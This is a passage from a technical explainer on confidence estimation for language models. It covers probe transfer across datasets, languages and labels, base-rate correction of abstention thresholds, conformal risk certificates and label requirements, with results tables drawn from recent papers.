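The best probe trained on short answers reached 0.69 on the eight other sets, about the same as the best untrained signal. With Llama, both scored 0.66, and with Gemma the untrained signal was slightly ahead (0.63 to 0.61). Since the untrained signals need no labels, a team has little reason to prefer these probes, although a probe takes less compute than semantic entropy, which requires several samples.

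One of the eight other sets also contained biographies, with almost the same prompt. The local probe's AUROC still fell from 0.78 to 0.65, while token entropy's rose slightly. One likely reason is that the claims were labeled differently. The judge compared claims from the training biographies with a reference text and marked anything not fully supported as wrong, but it had no reference text for the other set. It marked 33% of the claims as correct in the training biographies and 67% in the other set. The people in the two sets may also have differed in fame, so the labels might not account for the whole drop.

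The probe can read a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Qwen3 4B read claims written by Qwen3 8B, internal variance still had an AUROC of 0.69 on the eight other sets. So this signal probably measures, at least in part, how plausible a claim is to a language model, not only the writing model's uncertainty. But the choice of reading model matters, since the lookback ratio's AUROC fell to 0.44 when Gemma read the same claims.

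### Differences that appear only after the move

Srey and colleagues' seven-dataset test has no untrained baseline, because they put all 19 sets of features through a trained probe. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) included an untrained baseline in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes for ProbeDrift, a set of tests in which the training data becomes steadily less like the test data. Every probe had 1,800 training examples, so differences in the amount of data can't explain the results.

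The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three short-answer question sets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA). A ratio of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. "Mixed" training used nine other question-answering and summarisation datasets.

| Signal | Same dataset | Mixed | One question-answering dataset | Three summarisation datasets | One summarisation dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
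| Probe on middle-layer hidden states | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on last-layer hidden states | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Two-layer transformer on attention and token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The best probes outperformed the untrained probability by 0.06 on the dataset they were trained on, but did worse than it by at least 0.11 on every other dataset. The only trained methods that outperformed it on a new dataset were two hybrids that already included that probability, and they did so only after mixed training, by 0.02 and 0.04.

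Rejecting answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average. A negative ratio therefore means that rejecting answers by the score gave lower accuracy than answering everything, averaged over the levels of rejection. A team that trained the transformer on summaries and used it for questions would have done better to answer every question.

Some design choices made little difference on the source dataset but a large difference when the signal was applied to a new task. The next table shows results averaged over six models and three datasets.

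| Layer | Tokens | Same dataset | Mixed training | Summarisation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Average of the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last | Average of the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle | Last of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A team that compared these designs on the source dataset would see differences of at most 0.04 and might choose any of them. The advantage of averaging over the answer appears only when the task changes, and even mixed training doesn't reveal it.

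The size of the probe mattered less. In a test with Llama and Gemma, a four-layer network trained on summaries by gradient descent had a ratio of 0.25, and a linear probe trained the same way had 0.26. A linear probe calculated directly as the best fit to the training data had only 0.05, so choosing a simple probe doesn't guarantee good transfer. More data of the same kind didn't help much either. With Llama, using four times as many examples raised the ratio after summarisation training from 0.30 to 0.32.

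The hidden states still contained the useful information, since linear probes worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset. But the relation between the hidden states and correctness changed, as in the example with recognition and answer length.

These differences in testing help explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether probes transfer. Stacey and colleagues reviewed such papers and found that no two used the same combination of datasets. Of those that tested transfer, 54% tried only one kind of change, and 46% did not compare their probes with a strong untrained signal.

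### Changing the label

Stacey and colleagues also tested what happens when only the definition of a correct answer changes. They used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, and measured correctness in two ways. One was AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer agrees with the reference, and the other was GPT-5's judgment. The ratios are for Llama.

| Label in training | Label in testing | Same dataset | Mixed training | Summarisation training |
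|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

A probe trained on GPT-5's labels had a ratio of 0.69 when GPT-5 also judged the test answers, and −0.08 when AlignScore judged them. With the same model and questions, changing the label lowered the ratio more than most changes of task did. AlignScore gave low scores when Llama answered only "yes" or "no", so it partly measured the form of the answer.

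These results come from single training runs on one dataset, but they show that a probe can seem to fail on a new task because of a new label rather than the task itself. A probe may also seem to work on a new task if both datasets use the same faulty label and the probe learns its faults.

A label can also change meaning between datasets even when its formula stays the same. Srey and colleagues compared labels from ROUGE-L, which counts shared words, with a human annotator's labels. The two agreed on 95% of answers in PopQA but only 55% in SciQ. If a probe were trained on ROUGE-L labels from one dataset and tested on the other, the meaning of the labels would change unintentionally between training and testing.

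### Transfer between languages

Probes transfer better when the label and the questions stay the same. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers in French and used it on other languages without further training. The probe learns a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, so it can favour the most useful layers. It gave the most weight to the middle layers, where Stacey and colleagues found the best transfer.

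The questions came from two datasets that include each question in many languages. MKQA has factual questions from Google users, and Global-MMLU has exam questions, which Kyriakou and colleagues used without the multiple-choice options. A GPT-4.1 model labelled the answers in every language. The table compares AUROCs for Qwen3 8B with those of a probe trained on the test language.

| Test language | MKQA, French probe | MKQA, local probe | Global-MMLU, French probe | Global-MMLU, local probe |
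|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The French probe did almost as well on Spanish as a probe trained on Spanish, and lost 0.04 to 0.09 on Polish and English. These losses are small compared with those in ProbeDrift. They tended to be larger for languages less similar to French, so a team could try the probe on related languages first and collect labels for distant ones.

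The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On Spanish MKQA questions, the French probe's calibration error was 0.20, compared with about 0.11 for the local probe, although their AUROCs were almost equal.

Translated datasets make transfer easy to study because the topics and format stay the same, but this also makes them a mild test. No test question should be a translation of a training question. Otherwise, the probe may simply have learned which questions are hard.

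### Transfer to damaged images

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied models that answer questions about text in images, such as the speed limit on a road sign. They trained probes on HierText, a set of photos with text, and tested them on four altered versions:

- White boxes covered some of the text.
- Random noise made the image less clear.
- New wording made the question ask about text that wasn't there.
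- The model's answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

Only two of these involve damage to the image. The measure was abstention accuracy, the share of decisions in which the system answered when it was right or declined when it would have been wrong. It averaged 0.825 on the altered versions and was usually higher there than on the original photos. Yao and colleagues conclude that the probes learned a general signal of uncertainty.

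The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because abstention accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If the alterations made 90% of the answers wrong, a system that never answered would score 0.90. The rise in abstention accuracy on the altered versions may therefore mean only that the model made more mistakes and the probes declined often. AUROC would measure whether the probes can tell right answers from wrong ones, provided that the model still gave some right answers. A probe that reads the answer could also be detecting the phrase "I'm not sure".

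The same kind of probe did much worse on other datasets. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a group of probes on hidden states reached an abstention accuracy of 0.763 on charts, maps and web pages, the data they were trained on, but averaged only 0.537 on three other datasets. One of these, EgoTextVQA, contains videos filmed by a person or from a car. The probes scored 0.547 on it, while a system that never answered would have scored about 0.63.

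Measuring agreement between five sampled answers requires no training. With a threshold set on the charts and maps, it averaged 0.680 on the same three datasets and was the best method overall after a change of dataset. Probes did better when they were trained on OCRBench v2, which covers the widest range of tasks. A probe on attention to the image then averaged 0.675 across the two models, slightly above agreement in the same comparison. But OCRBench v2 is also much larger than the chart and map data, so its variety may not be the only reason the probes improved.

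### Transfer between mathematics problems

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use a probe to stop a model partway through a solution. After each token, the probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be right:

$$V_t=P(\text{final answer is right}\mid \text{question and text so far})$$

Davidov and colleagues trained small two-layer probes on solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K and much harder problems from OlympiadBench. The system abstains as soon as a probe's output falls below a chosen value. Davidov and colleagues report that the probes generalised across datasets.

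Even without a change of dataset, the method helped most on hard problems. Phi-3 solved 16% of the OlympiadBench problems, but when the system answered only the most promising 10%, it got 64% of those right, compared with 34% for the other methods. For a Qwen model that solved 43%, the figures were 91% and 75%.

OlympiadBench is much harder than GSM8K, but in both, the model writes out its reasoning, the usual failure is a mistake in that reasoning, and a program can check the final answer. The difference in difficulty will still affect the probabilities, because a solution that looks fairly good may be much less likely to be right on OlympiadBench than on GSM8K.

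### Shared failures and shared labels

One possible explanation is that a probe transfers when both tasks have the same kind of failure and the same label, and fails when it has learned the format or topic of the source task. The results for languages and mathematics fit this explanation well, as do the failures of the lookback ratio when the format changed and of the PubMedQA probe when the label changed.

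ProbeDrift appears to contradict it. Training on MedQuAD, a set of medical questions and answers, gave a ratio of 0.26 on short-answer questions, while training on summaries gave 0.32 to 0.35, even though one would expect training on questions to work better for questions. The results for each dataset suggest a reason. In this table, GPT-5 judges the test answers, and the model is again Llama.

| Test questions | Trained on MedQuAD | Trained on three summarisation datasets | Trained on one summarisation dataset |
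|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CoQA | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SciQ | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The model has to answer TriviaQA questions from memory, and the signal trained on MedQuAD carried over better to that task. The signal trained on summaries carried over better to CoQA, where the questions are about a passage and a typical mistake is to misread the text, as in a summary. Transfer may therefore depend on whether the answers in the training task and the new task come from the same place. TriviaQA and CoQA differ in this way, though both are called "question answering".

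SciQ fits only if the prompts included the supporting passages that come with most of its questions. They may well have included them, since 93% of SciQ answers were correct, compared with 63% of TriviaQA answers. The gap on TriviaQA could also be due to chance, because repeated runs of a similar test varied by about 0.10.

Other cases fit less well. Yao and colleagues' datasets all involve reading text in images, yet hidden-state probes trained on one dataset often failed on another. Possible reasons are that charts and maps may require more interpretation than road signs and that each dataset has its own scoring rules, but these are guesses. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained predictor, however, ranked arithmetic questions very well, although forgetting a fact and miscalculating are different failures. Perhaps arithmetic questions vary so much in difficulty that a rough estimate of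 it is enough to rank them.

Training on a wide range of sources might also explain good transfer. In ProbeDrift, mixed training worked better than anything except training on the target itself. But with Llama, training on three summarisation datasets was hardly better than training on one when the test was short-answer questions (0.35 and 0.32). Variety seems to help mainly when it includes something close to the target.

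A team can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. It could ask questions that weren't in the probe's training data, first in the original format and then as multiple choice, and compare the AUROCs. It could then keep the format and change the topic, or keep both and change the label. For the legal search tool, the label is the first thing to check, since the trivia probe was never trained to predict whether a document supports an answer.

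### Training a model to state its confidence

Whether training in stated confidence carries over to a new task also seems to depend on how the model gets its answer. *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) reports two families of tasks, those that require reasoning and those that require retrieving or copying information. Training a model to state its confidence on some reasoning tasks carried over to other reasoning tasks, often with better calibration and no loss of accuracy. Training on retrieval and copying also carried over within that family. But training on one family made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other.

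A frozen probe that transfers badly gives poor uncertainty scores but doesn't change the model's answers. Training a model to state its confidence changes the model itself, so bad transfer can also make its answers worse. A team that trains stated confidence should therefore include accuracy in its transfer matrix, along with AUROC and calibration error.

The training also made the length of the model's reasoning depend on its confidence, and the model began to check its own work. These habits could help on a mathematics problem but might do little when the model only has to find a sentence in a document. This is one possible reason for the split, but the paper's own explanation is that confidence means something different in each family, so it separates uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence is. Training with this distinction restored transfer between the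 families.

The reliability of stated confidence varies between tasks even without such training. *BAS* (2026) found that leading models had almost no calibration error on MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical questions, but were severely overconfident on some harder tasks. Testing only on MedQA would not have revealed this overconfidence.

### Agents and tasks with many steps

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make the choice of label harder. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) extends confidence estimation from reasoning to agents. A probe trained on single answers predicts whether one answer is right, but a user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it succeeds about 60% of the time. But some mistakes do no lasting harm because the agent notices and corrects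 them.

Davidov and colleagues raise the same problem for mathematical reasoning. A model may reach the right answer halfway through and then change it, or recover from a wrong one, so they train their probe on the final result. A team working with an agent could do the same by labelling each step with the outcome of the whole run.

In such a dataset, fifty runs of twenty steps give 1,000 labelled steps but only 50 outcomes, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of steps. If steps from one run appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score well by recognising which run a step came from. The team should therefore put each run entirely in either the training or the test data, and base its margin of error on the number of runs.

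## Setting the abstention threshold on the new task

A threshold that worked on trivia can fail on legal questions in three ways, each with its own remedy.

| What changed on the target task | Effect of the old threshold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets fewer answers right, but right answers score as they did before, and so do wrong ones | The system accepts too many wrong answers | Correct the scores, or move the threshold |
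| The scores of right and wrong answers overlap more | Abstention catches fewer errors, or costs more right answers | Find a better signal |
| Wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones | Abstention makes the system less accurate | Stop using the signal |

### A change in the base rate

The base rate here is the share of the model's answers that are right. Suppose it was 70% on the source task and is 40% on the target task. Suppose also that the signal was calibrated on the source task, so 80% of the answers with a score of 0.80 were right. Bayes' rule then gives the probability for the target task:

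$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that an answer with a given score is right, and π is the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment.

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4:1. The base-rate odds fall from 7:3 to 4:6, so the score's odds are multiplied by 2/7. This gives new odds of 8:7 and a corrected score of about 0.53.

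If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3, answering gains *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. Using the old score of 0.80, the team would answer and expect to gain 0.20 on average. Using the corrected score of 0.53, it would abstain, because answering would lose 0.87 on average. The team can raise its threshold on the old scores from 0.75 to 0.91 instead of correcting every score.

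*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates that even the best possible classifier needs this correction. In its example, two classes are equally common on the source task, but one makes up 80% of the target task. A case that is equally likely to belong to either class on the source task has an 80% chance of belonging to the more common class on the target task.

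The correction assumes that the distribution of scores among right answers is the same on both tasks, as is the distribution among wrong answers. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input doesn't. In a simple case of covariate shift, the target task has more low-scoring questions, but an answer with a given score is as likely to be right as before. The table compares the two kinds of shift for 120 questions and a signal with two possible scores.

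| | Source task | Target with prior probability shift | Target with more low-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 0.80 | 100, of which 80 right | 86, of which 46 right | 40, of which 32 right |
| Answers scoring 0.20 | 20, of which 4 right | 34, of which 2 right | 80, of which 16 right |
| Base rate | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Share right at 0.80 | 80% | 53% | 80% |

Both targets have a base rate of 40%, but the correction is right for only one of them. In the last column, the correction would make the system decline 40 answers, 80% of which are right. The team can find out which case it has by labelling some target answers that score about 0.80.

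Setting the threshold also requires an estimate of the new base rate, the share of answers on the target task that are right. If 40 of 100 randomly chosen target answers are right, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The corrected score is then between 0.42 and 0.63, and the decision to abstain is the same throughout that range.

### One threshold for two datasets

In an early study of the problem, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used a small language model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, and measured its confidence by the probability it gave its preferred answer. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on the other questions.

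A change in base rate could explain this whole drop. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right and an average of 39% of the others. Correcting for these rates turns 80% into about 37%, which is slightly too cautious but much closer to 45% than the uncorrected 80% is.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict errors from the top answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. Its training examples came from SQuAD and one dataset that wasn't in the test. With accuracy held at 80%, coverage rose from 48.2% to 56.1%, while a perfect signal would have reached 74.9%. The advantage almost disappeared when all the test questions came from one source. So plain confidence ranked answers within a source about as well as the second model did, and its main weakness was that the same score corresponded to different accuracy in different sources.

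Newer models have the same problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used TriviaQA labels to convert P(True), the model's own judgment of its answer, into a probability, and then applied the result to PopQA. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, so the break-even probability was again 0.75. A system that never answered would have scored 0.75, but the transferred threshold scored only 0.684. It accepted answers to 29% of the questions, and only about 52% of those answers were right.

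The conversion kept the scores in the same order, so using labels from the wrong dataset could change only the threshold. When Moon took the labels from the same mix of questions as the test, the method did slightly better than never answering, by 0.012 points.

### Easy and hard questions

A model can be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability.

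Across 11 models, average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the actual probability, but by far too little. Psychologists have long found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, so it responds too little when difficulty changes.

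Recalibrating on the 20-year questions would make the problem worse on the one-year questions. Raising 80.5% to 92.0% adds about 1.02 to the log-odds, and the same addition would raise 34.2% to 59%.

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models on LifeEval. Their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for chat models, and their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the effect may be smaller now.

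*BAS* measures what such errors cost someone who uses stated confidence to decide when to answer. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the break-even probability (a cost of 3 gives 0.75). The system answers if its confidence *s* is at least *t*. Averaging over all values of *t* from 0 to 1 gives

$$U=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

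A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 80% confidence and −3.62 at 99%. A system that never answers scores 0, so a negative average means acting on the model's confidence was worse than never answering.

| Model | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | MedQA (medical multiple choice) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.48 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Grok-3 | −0.90 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.57 | −3.81 |

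All 12 models tested, which are now old, had a positive score on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on MedQA but −5.06 on AIME, where it solved only 11.7% of the problems and was still highly confident.

### What recalibration cannot restore

Recalibration can make a signal harmless without making it useful. *BAS* applied isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, to five models on SimpleQA. For Llama 3.3, this cut the calibration error from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised the score from −2.97 to 0.02. But the highest score among the five models after recalibration was 0.026, so a user who followed the recalibrated confidence would have gained almost nothing over never answering.

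Rescaling leaves the answers in the same order, so it can help the team choose a better threshold but can't make the signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kamath and colleagues found this limit with unanswerable questions. They tested confidence on SQuAD 2.0, where many passages don't contain the answer. Even at the threshold that maximized its score on that dataset, confidence scored only 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that always gave the majority label.

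### When abstention lowers accuracy

Suppose a model gives *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, and the threshold keeps a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. Abstention raises accuracy if

$$\frac{aR}{aR+bW}>\frac{R}{R+W}$$

Multiplying both sides by both denominators gives

$$aR^2+aRW>aR^2+bRW$$

The terms in *R*² cancel, and dividing by *RW* leaves *a* > *b*. So abstention raises selective accuracy only if the threshold keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

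The table applies this to 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Without abstention, accuracy is 60%.

| | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source task | 480 (80%) | 80 (20%) | 86% |
| Target task, weaker ranking | 420 (70%) | 240 (60%) | 64% |
| Target task, reversed ranking | 360 (60%) | 320 (80%) | 53% |

The base rate is 60% in every row, so the base-rate correction would change nothing. With the weaker ranking, the system loses 180 correct answers to gain four percentage points of accuracy. With the reversed ranking, it declines 320 questions and is less accurate than if it had answered every question or declined 320 at random.

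Although 75% of the 320 answers it rejects in the last row are right, flipping the signal is risky unless the team knows what caused the reversal and expects it to last. If misleading documents caused it, for example, the flipped signal would reject answers based on good documents.

A threshold can also do harm when AUROC is above 0.5. Suppose most wrong answers score low but a few score extremely high. A loose threshold might keep 540 right answers and 200 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 73%. A strict one might keep only 60 right answers and 80 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 43%. If scores are spread evenly between these points, AUROC is about 0.64. A team that saw errors among the accepted answers might tighten the threshold and lower accuracy.

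### When higher accuracy isn't worth the lost answers

Abstaining can be a mistake even if it raises accuracy on the questions answered. Suppose a quiz app gains 1 point for a right answer, loses half a point for a wrong one, and scores zero when it abstains. If it answers all 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, it scores 400. A threshold that keeps 300 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones raises accuracy from 60% to 75% but lowers the score to 250.

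The threshold lowered the score because half of the answers it rejected were right, and under this scoring an answer is worth giving if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead, the same threshold would raise the score from −600 to 0.

This assigns no penalty to abstention, but a user who gets no answer may have to pay a lawyer or wait a day. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 3 for a wrong answer, the break-even falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

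When Moon reversed the direction of transfer, the system abstained too often. With labels from PopQA and a break-even of 0.75, it accepted only 11% of TriviaQA questions. About 89% of its answers to those questions were right, so a looser threshold could probably have allowed more answers worth giving.

### What a risk certificate assumes

Some methods give a threshold a statistical guarantee, such as 95% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. Many of them belong to or grew out of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples and make few assumptions about the shape of the data. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple version. For each possible threshold, one counts the accepted answers *n* and the errors among them *k*, then computes an upper bound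 on the true error rate. One uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. The exact bound at 95% confidence is

$$\text{upper bound}=\text{95th percentile of Beta}(k+1,\;n-k)$$

With one error in 28 accepted answers, the observed error rate is 3.6%. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(2, 27), about 16%, so this threshold would fail a 10% limit. If the true error rate were 16%, a team would see one error or none in 28 answers only about 5% of the time.

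The guarantee requires the labelled and future answers to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random halves of one dataset meet this condition. Davidov and colleagues repeatedly split their test sets this way and set a threshold on one half for a chosen abstention rate. On average, the abstention rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the chosen rate. Labelled trivia answers and future legal answers don't meet the condition, so a certificate from trivia implies nothing about the error rate on legal questions.

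An error limit can fail to hold even if the questions come from the same dataset. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold to keep the error rate within 10%, using science questions split equally between easy, medium and hard. They then tested the threshold on a mix that was half hard and only 17% easy. With Qwen3 4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions cut the share of trials over the limit to zero for Qwen and Llama, but only to 11% for a Gemma model whose scores ranked answers poorly.

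Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step, the error rate among answers accepted at the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. They attribute this to reasoning producing more spread-out probabilities, but that alone would only make the threshold accept fewer answers. Answers with the same score must also have become less reliable. Resetting the threshold with new labels lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally did not require a new threshold.

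In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to make thresholds more reliable for models that choose from a list of options. They changed the subject, the frequency of each label or the options, and certified thresholds for a 10% error limit at 90% confidence. With a score trained to predict errors on the original tasks and two other datasets, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. It did so in 5 to 15 tests with the model's highest probability and in 9 to 14 with conformal prediction sets, though these sets guarantee something slightly different. As in Kamath and colleagues' study, training on examples from other datasets seems to have helped. But Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a shift that the calibration data doesn't include.

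Thresholds sometimes carry over to a new task, though this isn't guaranteed. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and used them on FactScore, and error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets. Both benchmarks test facts in longer texts, so the change of task was fairly mild.

A certificate also applies only to the definition of correctness used to produce it. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so their certificates limit the share of answers below that threshold, which may not equal the share of false answers.

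### How many labels the team needs

The exact bound shows how many accepted answers from the target task a team must label to certify a threshold at 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Accepted answers needed for a 10% limit | Accepted answers needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

These numbers apply to one threshold the team chose in advance. If the team tries ten and picks the best, it can keep the guarantee by dividing the 5% chance of a false certificate among them. Certifying a 10% limit then takes 51 error-free answers instead of 29. Dong and Shinnou's proof divides the chance this way, but it doesn't cover their published algorithm, which tries every observed score as a threshold and keeps the loosest that passes, without dividing the chance. Saeed and colleagues don't need to divide it because they test thresholds from strictest to loosest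 and stop at the first failure.

Salem and colleagues measured how coverage grows with the number of labels. They moved Llama 3.1 8B from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, to the science questions in ARC, again with a 10% limit.

| Labelled ARC questions | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ARC labels only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Coverage, ARC and MMLU-Pro labels pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

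With 25 labels, no threshold can pass, because even 25 answers without an error give an upper bound of 11% on the error rate, which is above the limit. Dong and Shinnou say that when no threshold passes, the limit is unattainable for that model and signal, but here the team would only have needed more labels. Pooling the two datasets gave higher coverage with few ARC labels and lower coverage with 100 or more, and the pooled certificate doesn't strictly apply to ARC.

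Recalibration can appear to need fewer labels than it does. In *BAS*, 50 labels raised one model's score on SimpleQA to about zero, and 1,000 labels did no better. But that model got only 12% of the questions right, so the labels were mainly needed to establish that it should hardly ever answer. Moon tested a case in which some answers were worth giving, using TriviaQA labels and a mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a threshold based on 100 labels did worse than never answering (−0.042 points per question), while one based on 200 did better (+0.023). Using all 2,540 labels raised the score only to +0.036.

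Checking whether abstention does harm requires labels for rejected answers as well as accepted ones. In the example with the reversed ranking, 100 randomly chosen answers would include about 60 right ones and 40 wrong ones. The threshold would keep 36 of the right answers (60%) and 32 of the wrong ones (80%). That difference of −20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18, so 100 labels would just be enough to reveal the harm. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,200 labels.

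## Combining signals and choosing the response

Resetting a threshold can't make a signal detect something it doesn't measure. The legal search tool has to detect wrong answers, unanswerable questions and unsupported statements, so it will probably need several signals and a rule for combining them.

| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold on each signal | The system answers only if every signal passes | Every extra check also rejects some good answers |
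| One learned score | A small model predicts errors from all the signals, and the team sets one threshold | The learned weights may not suit a new task |
| A fallback | The system uses a trained signal on familiar inputs and an untrained one elsewhere | The untrained signal may also be poor |
| A response for each cause | The signals decide whether to answer, retrieve, ask or abstain | The system has to identify the cause |

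In a learned score, one signal can make up for another. Suppose the score is 0.7 times confidence plus 0.3 times evidence support, and the threshold is 0.65. An answer with a confidence of 0.98 and no support scores 0.69 and passes. This may suit a quiz app, but the legal tool needs a separate threshold on support, because confidence can't replace a missing document.

Separate thresholds can reject too many good answers. If four checks each independently reject 10% of the good answers, only 66% of them pass all four.

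### Two limits and two thresholds

Wagner compared several of these rules on SelfAware. On that dataset, answer confidence had mostly separated right answers from wrong ones, and hidden states had separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Under the two-threshold rule, the system answers only if both scores are high enough. Wagner allowed the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model gets wrong. Wagner certified a rule if results on a separate set of questions showed, with 90% confidence, that it met both limits.

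The table shows how many of the model's right answers each rule kept on a third set of questions. Bold marks the certified rules.

| Rule | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence alone | **1 of 8** | 3 of 8 | **3 of 11** | **5 of 16** | 7 of 17 |
| Answerability alone | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | **6 of 11** | **7 of 16** | **6 of 17** |
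| Two thresholds | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 11 | **12 of 16** | **8 of 17** |
| One learned score | **7 of 8** | 6 of 8 | 8 of 11 | **13 of 16** | 8 of 17 |

With Llama, two thresholds covered 12 of the 16 right answers (75%), confidence alone covered 5 of the same 16 (31%), and the learned score covered 13 (81%). With so few answers, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 48% to 93% for two thresholds and from 11% to 59% for confidence alone. Two thresholds probably beat confidence alone, though by an uncertain amount. The one-answer difference between two thresholds and the learned score is too small to show which is better.

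Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data. With Llama, the two-threshold rule was certified in 68 of them and its average coverage was 0.59, so the 0.75 came from a fairly lucky split. With the three smaller models, the rule was certified in only 18 to 32 splits.

The tables in Wagner's paper show that both the two-threshold rule and answerability alone were certified at 14 billion parameters, although Wagner writes that only the two-threshold rule was. The two-threshold rule kept 8 right answers, and answerability alone kept 6. Each single threshold was certified with three of the five models, while the two-threshold rule and the learned score were each certified with two. Using both signals therefore seems to keep more right answers, but it didn't make certification more likely.

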